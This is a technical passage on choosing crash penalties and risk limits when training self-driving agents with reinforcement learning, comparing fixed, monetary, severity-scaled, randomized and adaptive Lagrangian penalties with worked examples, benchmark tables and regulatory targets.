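Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of four states: a start, a trap, a middle state and a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1. From the start, one action leads to the trap, and the other leads to the middle state and then to the goal. Without an extra penalty for the trap, the agent prefers it, because the total reward is −1 for reaching the trap and −2 for reaching the goal. The rewards range from −1 to 0, the longest route takes two steps, and the agent has full control, so D = 2 and C = 1. The formula gives −2, and the agent chooses the goal once the reward for entering the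 trap is below −2.

Now suppose that each move fails with probability p. A failed move at the start takes the agent where the other action leads, and after a failed move in the middle state, the agent has to try again. The good action ends safely with probability 1 − p and the bad one with probability p, so C = 1 − 2p for p below one half. The formula gives −4 at p = 0.25, where C is 0.5, and −10 at p = 0.4, so the penalty is larger when the agent has less control.

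Nangue Tasse and colleagues state that any penalty larger than the formula's value makes the best policy safe, and that any smaller one makes it unsafe whatever the task rewards are. The claim about smaller penalties is wrong. At p = 0.25, the safe policy has a higher return than the unsafe one once the penalty exceeds about 2.33, so a penalty of 3 is enough even though the formula gives 4. Their plots also show safe policies at smaller penalties when p is close to one half.

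Changing the task reward widens the gap. Suppose no moves go wrong and the reward for reaching the goal is 10. The safe route now returns 9, so the agent takes it even with no extra penalty for the trap. But r_max has risen to 10, so the formula gives a penalty of 22. The formula's penalty is therefore large enough, but often much larger than necessary.

Calculating D and C exactly requires information about every policy, which nobody has for a real road. In practice, the agent tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any situation and uses the difference as the penalty, which treats C as 1. Chance accidents lower the agent's value estimates, which gradually raises the penalty. Because the method keeps the most extreme estimates, the penalty never falls, even if one of those estimates was wrong.

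Nangue Tasse and colleagues had an agent estimate its own penalty on a grid where it had to reach a goal without stepping into lava. A random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. They also tried fixed penalties from 0 to 5. Small ones led to unsafe routes and large ones slowed learning, while the agent's own estimate balanced safety and learning speed well. When random actions were more common, the agent estimated a larger penalty and took longer, safer routes, but it still failed more often because it started next to the lava.

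A harder test used a Safety Gym robot that had to steer past obstacles to a goal. Touching an obstacle ended the episode with a reward of −1. A standard algorithm and two designed to keep collisions below a limit all learned short, risky routes and collided often. With the estimated Minmax penalty, the standard algorithm collided far less but earned less reward. The standard algorithm was tested with only one fixed penalty, 1, so the comparison does not show that the Minmax penalty beats a well-chosen fixed one.

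The larger difficulty for driving is that the method is designed to minimize the probability of a collision. If the whole example trip counts as one step and the car must move, the rewards range from 8 to 10, and the smallest difference in collision probability is 0.0002, between slow and medium. The formula gives a penalty of 2 / 0.0002 = 10,000, so the car drives slowly. If the car may also park, the rewards range from 0 to 10 and the smallest difference is 0.0001. The penalty rises to 10 / 0.0001 = 100,000, and the car stays parked.

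Adding the crawling option, with its reward of 0.1 and collision probability of 0.000099, has a similar effect. The smallest difference, C, falls to 0.000001, the penalty for a car that has to move rises to 9.9 million, and the car crawls. A real car can change its speed by tiny amounts, so C can be arbitrarily close to zero and the penalty has no upper limit. The formula has no term for how much risk a designer will accept in return for a faster trip.

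The formula also gives every unsafe ending the same penalty. Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest multiplying the penalty by a smaller weight for lesser harms, such as breaking a vase rather than hitting a baby, but designers would still have to choose the weights.

### Putting a price on crashes

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything that matters about a trip in money. The reward would be the change in expected net profit for everyone affected, including passengers, pedestrians and the company. Designers already use money as the reward for tasks such as stock trading and tax collection, but Knox and colleagues knew of no one who had used it to train a driving agent.

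When every term is measured in the same currency, the designer doesn't have to invent a weight for each one. Fares cancel out because the company gains what the passenger pays. Raising them would therefore not make the car drive faster, whereas it might if the reward were the company's income.

To calculate a collision penalty, the designer adds up the costs of injuries, damage and lost time. A death counts as $14.2 million, the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life for 2025. That value is based on what people would pay to reduce their risk of death, and injuries can be valued the same way. If people would pay $5 on average to avoid a 1 in 1,000 risk of a sprained neck, one sprain counts as $5,000. All the other amounts in this table are invented, including $20 for an hour of lost time.

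| | Minor crash | Fatal crash |
|---|---|---|
| Injury or death | $5,000 | $14,200,000 |
| Repairs | $4,000 | $30,000 |
| Lost time | $200 (10 hours) | $10,000 (500 hours) |
| Collision penalty | $9,200 | $14,240,000 |

The penalty for a fatal crash is thus about 1,500 times the penalty for a minor one. If a trip is worth $10 to the people involved, driving is better than staying parked as long as fewer than about one trip in 1.4 million ends in a fatal crash. If minor crashes were the only risk, the threshold would be about one trip in 900.

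A flat penalty should equal the average cost of a crash, which depends heavily on the share of crashes that are fatal. If one crash in 1,000 is fatal, the average is about $23,400. In the example trip, where one unit of reward is worth $1, a penalty of that size makes the car drive slowly. If one in 100 is fatal, the average is about $151,500 and the car stays parked. A simulator that models collisions crudely may not provide this share, which also changes with speed.

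Designers could charge the agent the actual cost of each crash instead of an average, but this would make learning much harder. If one crash in 1,000 is fatal, a slow trip's return has a standard deviation of about $4,500, compared with about $234 when every crash is charged the same average cost. The agent would need about 370 times as many trips to estimate its expected return as precisely.

Some harms are hard to put a number on. Knox and colleagues give the example of a passenger who is frightened because the car brakes late, even though it stops safely. A survey could ask passengers how they felt, but people may report their feelings inaccurately and may not want to answer questions after every ride. Breaking traffic law has consequences such as fines, time in court and possibly time in prison, which are measured in different units.

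The designer also has to avoid counting a cost twice. If the reward function has one term for collisions and another for the car's repair bills, damage from a crash appears in both. Knox and colleagues suggest leaving repairs out of the collision term and counting them only in the repair term. The dollar amounts also go out of date. Knox and colleagues cited a value of $11.6 million for a statistical life in 2020, and the figure for 2025 is 22% higher.

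### Scaling the penalty by severity

Many designers want a severe crash to bring a larger penalty than a minor one but do not price either in money. They usually use speed as a substitute for harm. Abouelazm and colleagues set the penalty at

50 × (0.5 + 0.5 × v / v_max)

where v is the car's speed at the collision and v_max is its top speed, 6 metres per second. The penalty is 25 if the car is standing still and 50 at top speed. Arriving close to the middle of the lane brings a reward of 50, so a crash at top speed cancels one such arrival.

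At half the top speed, the penalty is 37.5, or 75% of the maximum, although the car has only a quarter of the kinetic energy it has at top speed. The formula therefore gives the agent a fairly weak reason to brake when it can no longer avoid a crash. It also uses only the agent's own speed, so a stationary car loses 25 whether another vehicle taps it or hits it hard.

*How to Brake?* uses the relative speed of the vehicles instead. The paper considers three cars in a row. The front car brakes hard, and the agent controls the middle one, which may hit the car ahead or be hit from behind. For a collision between vehicles A and B, the harm to A is

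harm to A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × u²

where m_A and m_B are their masses and u is their relative speed. If a 1,500 kg car and a 4,500 kg van collide at a relative speed of 10 metres per second, the harm is 75 for the car and 25 for the van. The lighter vehicle suffers more because the collision changes its speed more.

The agent's objective adds up the harm to all the vehicles, and the masses cancel out in the sum, so each collision contributes exactly u², or 100 in the example. The masses still affect how fast the vehicles move after the first impact, and so how bad a second one is. If a designer applied the same total to pedestrians, which the paper does not do, hitting a person would count no more than hitting a van at the same relative speed. A designer who cares about who gets hurt has to weight the harm differently for each type of victim.

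Squaring the speed can also change which crash the agent prefers. Suppose the middle car can have either one collision at 10 metres per second or two at 6. The single collision does less harm if harm is proportional to speed (10 against 12), but the two slower collisions do less if harm is proportional to the square of speed (72 against 100). The paper measures harm by the square, but the penalty in its training reward is proportional to the relative speed.

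Scaling the penalty does not guarantee a low crash rate. Abouelazm and colleagues trained three agents with the same collision penalty but different additional terms, and tested them at intersections with different amounts of traffic.

| Terms in addition to the collision penalty | Collisions, half the maximum traffic | Collisions, maximum traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Progress and traffic rules | 42.5% | 61.9% |
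| Also driving style and comfort | 35.5% | 62.7% |
| Also a penalty for getting dangerously close | 19.6% | 38.8% |

The penalty for getting close reduced collisions considerably in both conditions. It depends on the distance to other vehicles and how quickly each could brake, so the agent is penalized before it crashes. But even the best agent, with the same reward function, collided about twice as often when traffic doubled.

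### Training one agent on many penalties

A designer can train an agent without first settling on one penalty by drawing the penalty at random for each car, as Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did in their simulator, GIGAFLOW. Each agent observes its own reward weights but not those of other agents, so it has to handle other cars without information about how cautious they are. Some agents drove carefully, others often ran red lights, and a few would drive against traffic.

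After training, the operator can change the driving style by changing the input. With a single fixed penalty, the designer would have to train a new agent for each style.

Several groups have adopted this design with small differences. Distelzweig and colleagues draw a weight α between 0 and 3 and set the collision penalty at α + 0.1v, where v is the speed in metres per second. *Pictura* (2026), a driving simulator that also follows GIGAFLOW's reward design, draws its collision weight from the same range. Its simulated pedestrians receive only the rewards for reaching their goal and avoiding collisions. Sisask and colleagues instead multiply the whole penalty, including the speed term, by their weight C. This matters for the most reckless drivers, since at 10 metres per second a car with α = 0 still loses 1 for a collision, while a car with C = 0 loses nothing.

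Reckless agents also affect how the others learn. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, a crashed car stays where it stopped, as an obstacle for the rest. In the Tartu simulator, 49% of collisions involved a car with a collision-penalty weight below 0.1. If the weights are evenly spread, 19% of pairs of cars include such a car, so those pairs were about four times as likely to collide as others. The other car's weight made little difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that avoiding a collision takes cooperation, which limits what one careful driver can prevent.

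### Recent penalties compared

The next table shows recent penalties for a collision at 5 metres per second, each divided by the reward for arriving so that they can be compared. For Sisask and colleagues, arriving means reaching all eight waypoints on the longest routes.

| Source | Penalty at 5 m/s | Reward for arriving | Penalty divided by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaeger and colleagues | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
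| Sisask and colleagues | 0 to 1.5 | 2 | 0 to 0.75 |
| Abouelazm and colleagues | 45.8 | 50 | 0.92 |
| Khanzada and Kwon | 500 | 200 | 2.5 |
| Distelzweig and colleagues | 0.5 to 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 to 3.5 |

The comparison is rough because it leaves out rewards and penalties along the way, such as those for progress and speed, which can add up to more than the reward for arriving. It also leaves out the future reward lost when a crash ends the episode, which matters far more than the stated penalty in Jaeger and colleagues' setup.

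Even so, these penalties are clearly far too small to be estimates of what a crash costs. In the money example, an average crash costs $23,400 and a trip is worth $10, so the penalty is 2,340 times the value of the trip, while the highest ratio in the table is 3.5. Most of the simulated drives are also much shorter than a $10 trip, so a realistic ratio for them would be even higher. Such small penalties can still work because these cars usually give up little reward by driving safely.

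### Choosing a setting for the road

Drawing the penalty at random only postpones the choice of a number. Suppose a designer draws K uniformly between 0 and 10,000 for the example trip. During training, 10% of the cars have a reason to drive fast, 40% to drive at medium speed and 50% to drive slowly. One network can learn all three speeds, but the operator still has to pick K before the car goes on the road.

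The range of K used in training limits what the operator can choose. If the designer draws K only between 0 and 3,000, the penalty is never large enough to make slow driving worthwhile, so even the highest setting produces driving at medium speed. The operator could enter a higher number, but the network wasn't trained on such values and may not respond sensibly.

Researchers often set the collision weight to the top of its range. Sisask and colleagues tested their agents with every reward weight at its maximum, and still concluded that collisions were too frequent for real roads. Distelzweig and colleagues defined three driving styles, giving the aggressive driver a collision weight of 0.3 and both the normal and cautious drivers the maximum of 3. The cautious driver differs from the normal one in other ways, such as losing reward above 10 metres per second instead of 20, and when it is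 within eight seconds, instead of three, of hitting the car ahead.

An operator doesn't need to retrain the model to change the setting, so they can at least measure the effect of each one before choosing. When Distelzweig and colleagues lowered the normal driver's collision weight from 3 to 0.3 and changed nothing else, the share of scenarios in which it caused a collision rose only from 3.7% to 4.9%. In 1,000 scenarios, that is 12 more collisions, some of which may be due to chance. The effect is small partly because the penalty also includes a speed term. At the driver's average speed of about 9 metres per second, the tenfold cut in the weight reduces the whole penalty by only about two thirds.

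Other changes had as much effect as the collision weight. Removing the penalty for closing in on the car ahead raised the collision rate by 1.1 percentage points. Distelzweig and colleagues also combined their self-play agent with a rule-based planner that takes control whenever it finds an acceptable path. Otherwise, it simulates several of the agent's preferred actions and picks the best. Among rule-following cars, this cut collisions caused by the agent from 4.0% to 0.8% of scenarios with the collision penalty unchanged.

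Knox and colleagues note that their tests of a reward function also apply when the designer chooses the weights after training. An operator can therefore calculate the indifference point for the chosen setting before using it. A company could let passengers choose between a cautious and an aggressive driving style, but pedestrians and other drivers would share the risk without any say in the choice.

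## Setting a risk limit and letting the penalty adjust

A designer who knows how many collisions to allow, but not which penalty leads to that number, can have an algorithm search for the penalty during training. The designer sets the risk limit d, and the algorithm raises the collision penalty K when the car crashes more often than d allows and lowers it when the car crashes less often. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such an adaptive penalty, which mathematicians call a Lagrange multiplier, as a learned price.

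### How the penalty adjusts

In each round, the agent drives with the current penalty, the algorithm measures the collision rate, and it then changes the penalty by this rule:

new K = old K + step size × (collision rate − d)

If the result is negative, K becomes zero, because a negative penalty would reward crashes.

In the example trip, suppose d is 0.0002, the step size is 1,000,000, and K has reached 4,950. Medium speed is best at that penalty, so the car crashes more often than the limit allows and K goes up by 100. At 5,050, slow driving is best, so K comes back down.

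| Round | K | Best option | Collision rate | Rate minus limit | Change in K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,950 | Medium | 0.0003 | +0.0001 | +100 |
| 2 | 5,050 | Slow | 0.0001 | −0.0001 | −100 |
| 3 | 4,950 | Medium | 0.0003 | +0.0001 | +100 |

The car keeps alternating between the two speeds. Its average collision rate is exactly 0.0002 and its average reward is 8.5, the highest possible under this limit. However, no fixed penalty makes that mixture of speeds the only optimal choice.

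Each change in K is proportional to the excess over the limit, so when K returns to an earlier value, the excesses and shortfalls since then have cancelled out and the average collision rate equals the limit. This holds even when the step size is far too large. With a step size of 100 million and K starting at zero, the car drives fast for one round, which raises K to 110,000. It then stays parked for two rounds and drives slowly for seven, until K is back at zero and the cycle repeats. The average collision rate over the ten rounds is again 0.0002, but the average reward is only 6.6, and in one round out of ten the car crashes at 6.5 times the permitted rate.

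If the step size is very small, K rises too slowly. With a step size of 10,000, K takes about 4,100 rounds to climb from zero to 5,000, and the car exceeds the risk limit in all of them.

These calculations use the exact collision rate, but in practice the algorithm has to estimate it by counting crashes. Suppose it counts them over 1,000 slow trips per round, with the step size back at 1,000,000. About nine rounds in ten contain no crash, so K falls by 200. In a round with one crash, the measured rate is 0.001 and K rises by 800. The penalty therefore moves by hundreds even when the car's driving hasn't changed.

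### Why stopping at one penalty can fail

The crash rate meets the limit only when averaged over many rounds. If training stops when K is 4,950, the trained car always drives at medium speed and crashes 50% more often than the limit allows. If training stops when K is 5,050, the car always drives slowly and crashes half as often as the limit allows.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show the same thing with their monitoring robot, which must divide its time between a centre and two regions. The algorithm raises a region's weight when the robot has spent too little time there and lowers it when the time is more than enough. At almost any moment, the robot's policy violates at least one requirement. But the robot switches policies as the weights change, and over many rounds its time in each region averages the required third.

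They prove that this works in general if the updates never stop. The agent meets its requirements in the long run with probability one, provided that some policy satisfies them with room to spare. Its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most

step size × B² / 2

where B is the largest amount by which a single step can miss a requirement. The guarantee is weak for rare crashes. If the whole example trip counts as one step, a collision exceeds the limit by almost 1, so a step size of 1,000,000 gives a guaranteed loss of no more than 500,000, on a trip worth at most 10. To bring the guaranteed loss down to 0.1, the designer would need a step size of 0.2, and K would then take more than 200 million rounds to climb to 5,000. The actual loss can be much smaller than the bound, as it is in the example.

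The weights must keep updating after training, so Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make the current weights an input to the policy. The agent trains with many different weights and learns the best response to each. In operation, the algorithm keeps updating the weights and the policy responds at once. The ordinary method instead retrains the policy in small steps as the weights change. With that method, their robot took about 8,000 rounds to react after a weight passed its switching point, and the weight overshot in the meantime. In a larger test of their own method, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it met all four requirements in each of 100 runs.

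Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' driving agent takes its collision weight as an input, so an operator could in principle use such a rule to set it. The operator would need to choose the step size carefully. Suppose the rule updates K after every trip in the example, with a step size of 1,000,000. A crash adds 999,800 to the penalty and each trip without a crash subtracts 200, so the car would stay parked for about 4,600 trips after a crash. With a step size of 1,000, a crash adds about 1,000 and a safe trip subtracts 0.2, so K would stay much closer to 5,000. Even then, the car would drive faster after a long spell without crashes than just after a crash.

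An operator could instead save the policies from different rounds and pick one at random for each trip. In the example, that means saving two policies, but a real training run produces a long series of neural networks, and storing them all is impractical. Averaging their parameters into one network doesn't help, because the averaged network doesn't behave like a mixture of the originals.

Moskovitz and colleagues look for a way to make the final policy itself satisfy the limit. They trained a simulated figure to walk while keeping its height below a threshold. Learning looked steady when averaged over several training runs, but in a single run the figure swung between walking normally and lying on the ground. To fix this, they replace the gradient in each update with twice the current gradient minus the previous one, so that training approaches the solution instead of circling it. They also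 prove that correcting only the penalty's updates is not enough in general, so the policy's updates need the same correction.

### The Safety Gym benchmark

Ray and colleagues made an early large comparison of adaptive penalties in OpenAI's Safety Gym, a set of 18 test environments they built from three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty. The robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases, pillars and moving objects. The layout changes at the start of every episode.

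Ray and colleagues set the limit at an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, so the robots could spend 2.5% of their time doing something unsafe. They trained two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, once with no penalty and once with an adaptive one. They also tested CPO, which calculates the penalty from scratch at every policy update. They did three training runs for each combination.

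| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO, adaptive penalty | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO, no penalty | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| TRPO, adaptive penalty | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

All the numbers are relative to PPO with no penalty. The violation is the amount by which the finished agent's average cost exceeds 25, and the cost rate is the average cost per step over all of training. With an adaptive penalty, PPO reduced the violation by more than 97% but kept only 24% of the return.

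PPO with an adaptive penalty lost the most return on the hardest tasks. It kept 35% of the return in the easier environments and 13% in the more crowded ones. With the four-legged robot, Doggo, it stayed close to the limit but earned no return, although PPO without a penalty learned to control the same robot well.

The benchmark shows that adaptive penalties could hold an average cost near a chosen limit. None of the agents had a fixed penalty, so the benchmark doesn't show whether adaptive penalties work better. It also doesn't show how much return the agents had to lose to stay within the limit, since better training might have led to higher returns under the same limit.

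Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, multiply the agent's reward by a weight that depends on the episode's expected total cost. With a cost limit of 25, the weight is about 1 when the expected cost is low, 0.67 at 24, zero at 25 and −2 at 26. On six Safety Gym tasks, this method and PPO with an adaptive penalty both ended up near the limit, but Zhang and Guo's method earned more reward on all six.

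They also loosened the limit early in training, starting it at 50 and lowering it to 25 over the first 1.5 million of 10 million steps. Without the looser early limit, the agent earned much less on one of the harder tasks and its results varied more. Knox and colleagues similarly suggest starting with a small penalty, but here the designer relaxes the limit instead.

### Oscillation and step size

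Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared adaptive penalties with fixed ones in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. For each task, they tried 25 fixed penalties, with ten training runs per penalty, and looked for the one at which the average cost met the limit. The right penalty varied a lot between tasks, and they found no general rule for guessing it.

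In the first four tasks that Spoor and colleagues tested, the adaptive penalty matched the best fixed one on two and beat it on the other two. They attribute this to the different path that learning takes. The adaptive penalty started at almost zero, so the agents could probably learn the task before the penalty began to matter much.

An expanded 2026 version of the study covers eight tasks and more than one limit per task, and its results show a less clear advantage. No method was consistently best, even on a single task, because the ranking could change with the limit. On one task, no method met a limit of 25. On another, the fixed penalty that should have produced a cost of about 25 produced 4.75.

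Meeting the limit on average also doesn't guarantee that a single training run will meet it. On a simulated hopping robot with a limit of 25, one method's cost averaged 24.5 across ten runs, with a standard deviation of 6.2. If the costs follow a bell curve, nearly half of such runs would end above the limit. A designer who trains one agent and puts it on the road depends on the result of a single run. Spoor and colleagues therefore ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than the one they want to meet.

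Adaptive penalties also tend to oscillate during training. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain why by comparing the usual update with a type of industrial controller. The penalty reflects the sum of all past excesses over the limit, so it is still high when the cost comes back down to the limit, and the agent keeps becoming more cautious than necessary. Stooke et al. add one term that depends on the current excess and another that depends on how fast the cost is rising, so the penalty can increase before the cost exceeds the limit.

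Stooke and colleagues reported steadier training, but later results are mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between their method and an ordinary adaptive penalty, even after a lot of tuning. Spoor and colleagues found that the extra terms can reduce oscillation but need careful tuning. However, they tested only one setting, which left out the term for rising cost.

Step sizes are part of the problem. In theory, the policy should adapt quickly and the penalty slowly, so that the policy has time to respond to each penalty before the penalty changes much. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (2026) lists the default settings in two widely used programs. The penalty's step size is 167 times the policy's in OpenAI's program and 117 times the policy's in the newer OmniSafe. These ratios are hard to interpret, because the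 two step sizes apply to different quantities and the policy may get many updates for each update of the penalty. Even so, a designer can't assume that the defaults follow the theory.

Researchers were still proposing remedies in 2026:

- *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) estimates the combined effect of everything else that changes the cost and corrects the penalty for it. The tests were all in simulation.
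- *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to set a separate penalty for each situation. The paper warns that this makes oscillation worse unless the designer stabilises it, partly because the network may wrongly penalise safe situations that resemble dangerous ones.
- Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the penalty respond smoothly and start before the average cost reaches the limit.

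Yu and colleagues note that, for a fixed policy, the formula for the best penalty gives zero whenever the cost is below the limit d and the largest permitted value whenever it is above. They smooth out this jump by adding a second measure of cost, which gives more weight to episodes with a high return after the penalty. The penalty becomes positive when the two measures add up to more than d. If every episode costs about the same, this happens when the cost reaches half of d.

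In tests based on a first-person video game, Yu and colleagues' agent scored higher than a human baseline while staying within the cost limit in six of 18 settings. But the method reaches the exact optimum only if the designer sets one of its parameters to a value that depends on the correct penalty, which the algorithm was supposed to find. Yu and colleagues therefore choose that parameter by experiment.

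Crashes are harder to limit than the unsafe steps in most of these benchmarks, which are common enough to count in every episode. Li and Okhrin apply the adaptive penalty to the risk that their driving agent's software predicts at each moment, so the agent gets feedback even on trips without a crash. How well the limit works then depends on how accurate the predictions are. For pedestrians and cyclists, Li and Okhrin made the predictions by adding some random error to the recorded future paths, which a car on a real road would not have.

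### Average trips and bad trips

A limit on the average cost allows some very bad episodes as long as enough others go well. Ray and colleagues describe two alternatives. A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's total cost reaches some level. A constraint on conditional value at risk limits the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst 1%.

*Saute RL* reports how differently these can turn out. It measured the cost per episode while a simulated car learned to reach goals among hazards:

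| Method | Average cost | Cost exceeded in 10% of episodes | Cost exceeded in 1% of episodes | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, adaptive penalty | 16.65 | 51 | 64 | 2.91 |
| Adaptive penalty with the extra terms | 13.72 | 48 | 83 | 2.91 |
| Adaptive penalty on conditional value at risk | 1.02 | 0 | 39 | 2.72 |
| The paper's own method | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 2.81 |

The method in the second row has a lower average cost than the one in the first, but its worst episodes are worse, so a designer who looked only at the average would choose it over the first. Limiting the worst cases cut the average cost by 94% compared with the first row and lowered the task score by about 7%, but one episode in 100 still had a cost of 39 or more.

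In the example trip, all three kinds of limit would rank the options the same way, because a trip has at most one collision and every collision is equally severe. The probability of a bad trip therefore equals the expected number of collisions. The average number of collisions in the worst 0.1% of trips is 0.1 for slow driving and 0.3 for medium, which is 1,000 times the collision probability in each case.

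The choice between limiting the average cost and limiting the worst cases matters when collisions vary in severity. Suppose one car scrapes a bumper on one trip in 100, at a cost of 1, and another has a serious crash on one trip in 10,000, at a cost of 100. Both average 0.01 per trip. But in the worst 0.01% of trips, the first car's average cost is 1 and the second's is 100. If the serious crash is in fact 100 times as bad as the scrape, there may be no reason to treat the cars differently. A limit on the worst cases makes sense for a designer who doubts that number, or who thinks that nobody should face a small chance of a very severe injury to spare others some scraped bumpers.

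Tail limits also need more data. To estimate the worst 0.01% of trips from 100 examples, a designer has to observe a million trips.

### Where the limit comes from

An algorithm can find K once it has d, but someone has to choose d. One obvious starting point is the rate at which people crash. Regulators also often refer to human drivers, though they don't always give a number. The UN's 2020 regulation on automated lane keeping prohibits the system from causing any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. A designer has to translate such phrases into a rate before an algorithm can use them.

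The European Union's 2022 rules for approving automated driving systems do suggest a number. They give one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative criterion. The table compares this with Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' target for sensing errors and their estimate for human drivers, for a 15-minute trip on which one collision in 1,000 is fatal:

| Basis for the limit | Deaths per hour | Collisions per trip |
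|---|---|---|
| Estimated human rate | 1 in 1 million | 0.00025 |
| EU indicative criterion | 1 in 10 million | 0.000025 |
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' target | 1 in 1 billion | 0.00000025 |

If the example trip lasted 15 minutes, the human rate would allow a mixture of slow and medium driving. Under the EU figure, the car could make only a quarter of its trips and would have to drive slowly on all of them. Under the strictest target, it could make only one trip in 400. A real car would need better driving or better sensors to be both safe enough and useful.

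The share of fatal collisions matters as much as the choice of standard. If one collision in 100 were fatal instead of one in 1,000, every limit in the last column would be a tenth as high. This is a reason to set separate limits for deaths, serious injuries and minor damage.

A strict limit is also hard to check. If a fleet has no fatal crash in N hours, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/N per hour. To show that it meets the EU figure, a fleet would need to drive about 30 million hours without a fatal crash, which is 750 million km at an average of 25 km/h.

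Robotaxi records are more informative about injuries. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compared 56.7 million miles (91 million km) of driving with human benchmarks and reported about 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. At 25 km/h, that distance takes about 3.6 million hours, and a fleet that exactly met the EU figure would average 0.36 deaths in that time. A record of this length is therefore too short to show whether a fleet meets the EU's figure for deaths, though it can show that the fleet injures fewer people than human drivers do.

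Such a record describes what a fleet achieved, so it doesn't by itself show what risk is acceptable. If d is the human crash rate and the technology could cut that rate tenfold, the limit permits crashes the operator could easily have prevented. A limit for training in a simulator also has a problem, because the collision rate there may be very different from the rate on the road, as Distelzweig and colleagues' tests in different kinds of traffic suggest.

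### No reason to be safer once the limit is met

When a car crashes less often than the limit allows, an adaptive penalty falls, sometimes to zero. This encourages the car to take as much risk as the limit allows, even though avoiding more collisions would still spare people harm.

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, keep a small incentive below the limit. If x is the cost minus the limit, the agent's loss, before a fixed multiplier, is x when x is positive and

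α × (e^(x/α) − 1)

when x is negative, where α sets the largest possible bonus. With α = 1, an agent that is 1 below the limit gets a bonus of 0.63, and one that is 3 below gets 0.95. The bonus levels off because a larger one could make the agent so cautious that it never completes its task. The method needs a multiplier at least as large as the correct adaptive penalty, so the designer still has to choose a number that is hard to know in advance.

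A simpler solution is to use both a fixed penalty, which discourages every crash, and a limit, which protects the public if the fixed penalty is too low. In the example trip, a fixed penalty of 9,000 makes the car drive slowly and crash on 0.01% of trips. This is half the limit of 0.02%, so the adaptive part of the penalty stays at zero. If traffic became eight times as dangerous, the fixed penalty alone would let the car keep driving slowly and crash on 0.08% of trips. The adaptive part would then rise until the car made only a quarter of its trips, which would bring the crash rate down to the 0.02% limit.

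A regulator can also lower the limit as cars improve, in the spirit of Vision Zero.

### Limits that the car can't meet

If the limit is stricter than anything the agent can achieve, the penalty rises forever. Suppose the car in the example has to make its trip and the risk limit is 0.00005. Its safest option is to drive slowly, which still carries a risk of 0.0001, so K goes up by 50 each round with a step size of 1,000,000. The car keeps driving slowly, which is sensible, but the growing penalty makes returns noisier and can prevent the agent from learning anything else. Designers often cap the penalty for this reason. One of the algorithms Spoor and colleagues tested had a cap of 100.

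If the car may stay parked, it can meet any limit. With a limit of 0.00005, K climbs from 5,000 to 80,000 over 1,500 rounds, during which the car crashes twice as often as the limit allows. After that, it alternates between driving slowly and staying parked. This nominally meets the limit, but half of the passengers never get their trip. Similarly, the Doggo robot in Safety Gym stayed near its limit without earning any reward.

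If the penalty keeps rising, the designer at least knows that something is wrong and can improve the car, restrict it to safer roads or reconsider the limit. With a fixed penalty, the car would crash more often than the designer wanted, and no change in the penalty would reveal the problem.

### Whether a limit only moves the value judgement

Critics say that a limit only moves the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues reply that designers can combine constraints with methods that learn what people want from human feedback. These methods can learn a cost function as well as a reward function. Ray and colleagues also expect learning to be easier when the agent's instructions separate what to do from what not to do, because an algorithm that uses a problem's structure has fewer possibilities to search. They present this as a conjecture, and their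 benchmark doesn't test it.

The reply is a better response to the worry about badly defined costs than to the worry about who decides how much harm is acceptable. Learning from human feedback could help define a dangerous manoeuvre, but it doesn't determine whether the public should accept one collision in 5,000 trips or one in 50,000.

A limit also implies a price, even if nobody states one. In the example trip, the penalty that the algorithm settles around depends on the limit:

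| Risk limit d | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Above 0.0013 | 0 |
| Between 0.0003 and 0.0013 | 1,000 |
| Between 0.0001 and 0.0003 | 5,000 |
| Below 0.0001 | 80,000 |

These are the same switching points as before. With a limit of 0.0002, the car gives up 1 unit of reward to avoid 0.0002 collisions, which is equivalent to a penalty of 5,000 per collision. If a unit of reward is worth $1 and an average crash costs $23,400, as in the earlier calculation, that penalty is less than a quarter of the cost of a crash. A limit of 0.00005 corresponds to a penalty of more than three times the cost. A limit of exactly 0.0001 is consistent with any penalty from 5,000 to 80,000, including 23,400.

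After training the agent under a chosen limit, a designer can check the limit by comparing the resulting penalty with an estimate of the harm a crash does. If the penalty is far below the estimate, the limit is probably too loose, because the car could prevent more crashes with delays that the avoided harm would justify. If the penalty is far above the estimate, the limit may be too strict, or there may be a reason for it that the estimate leaves out, such as a view that avoiding serious injury has priority over saving time.
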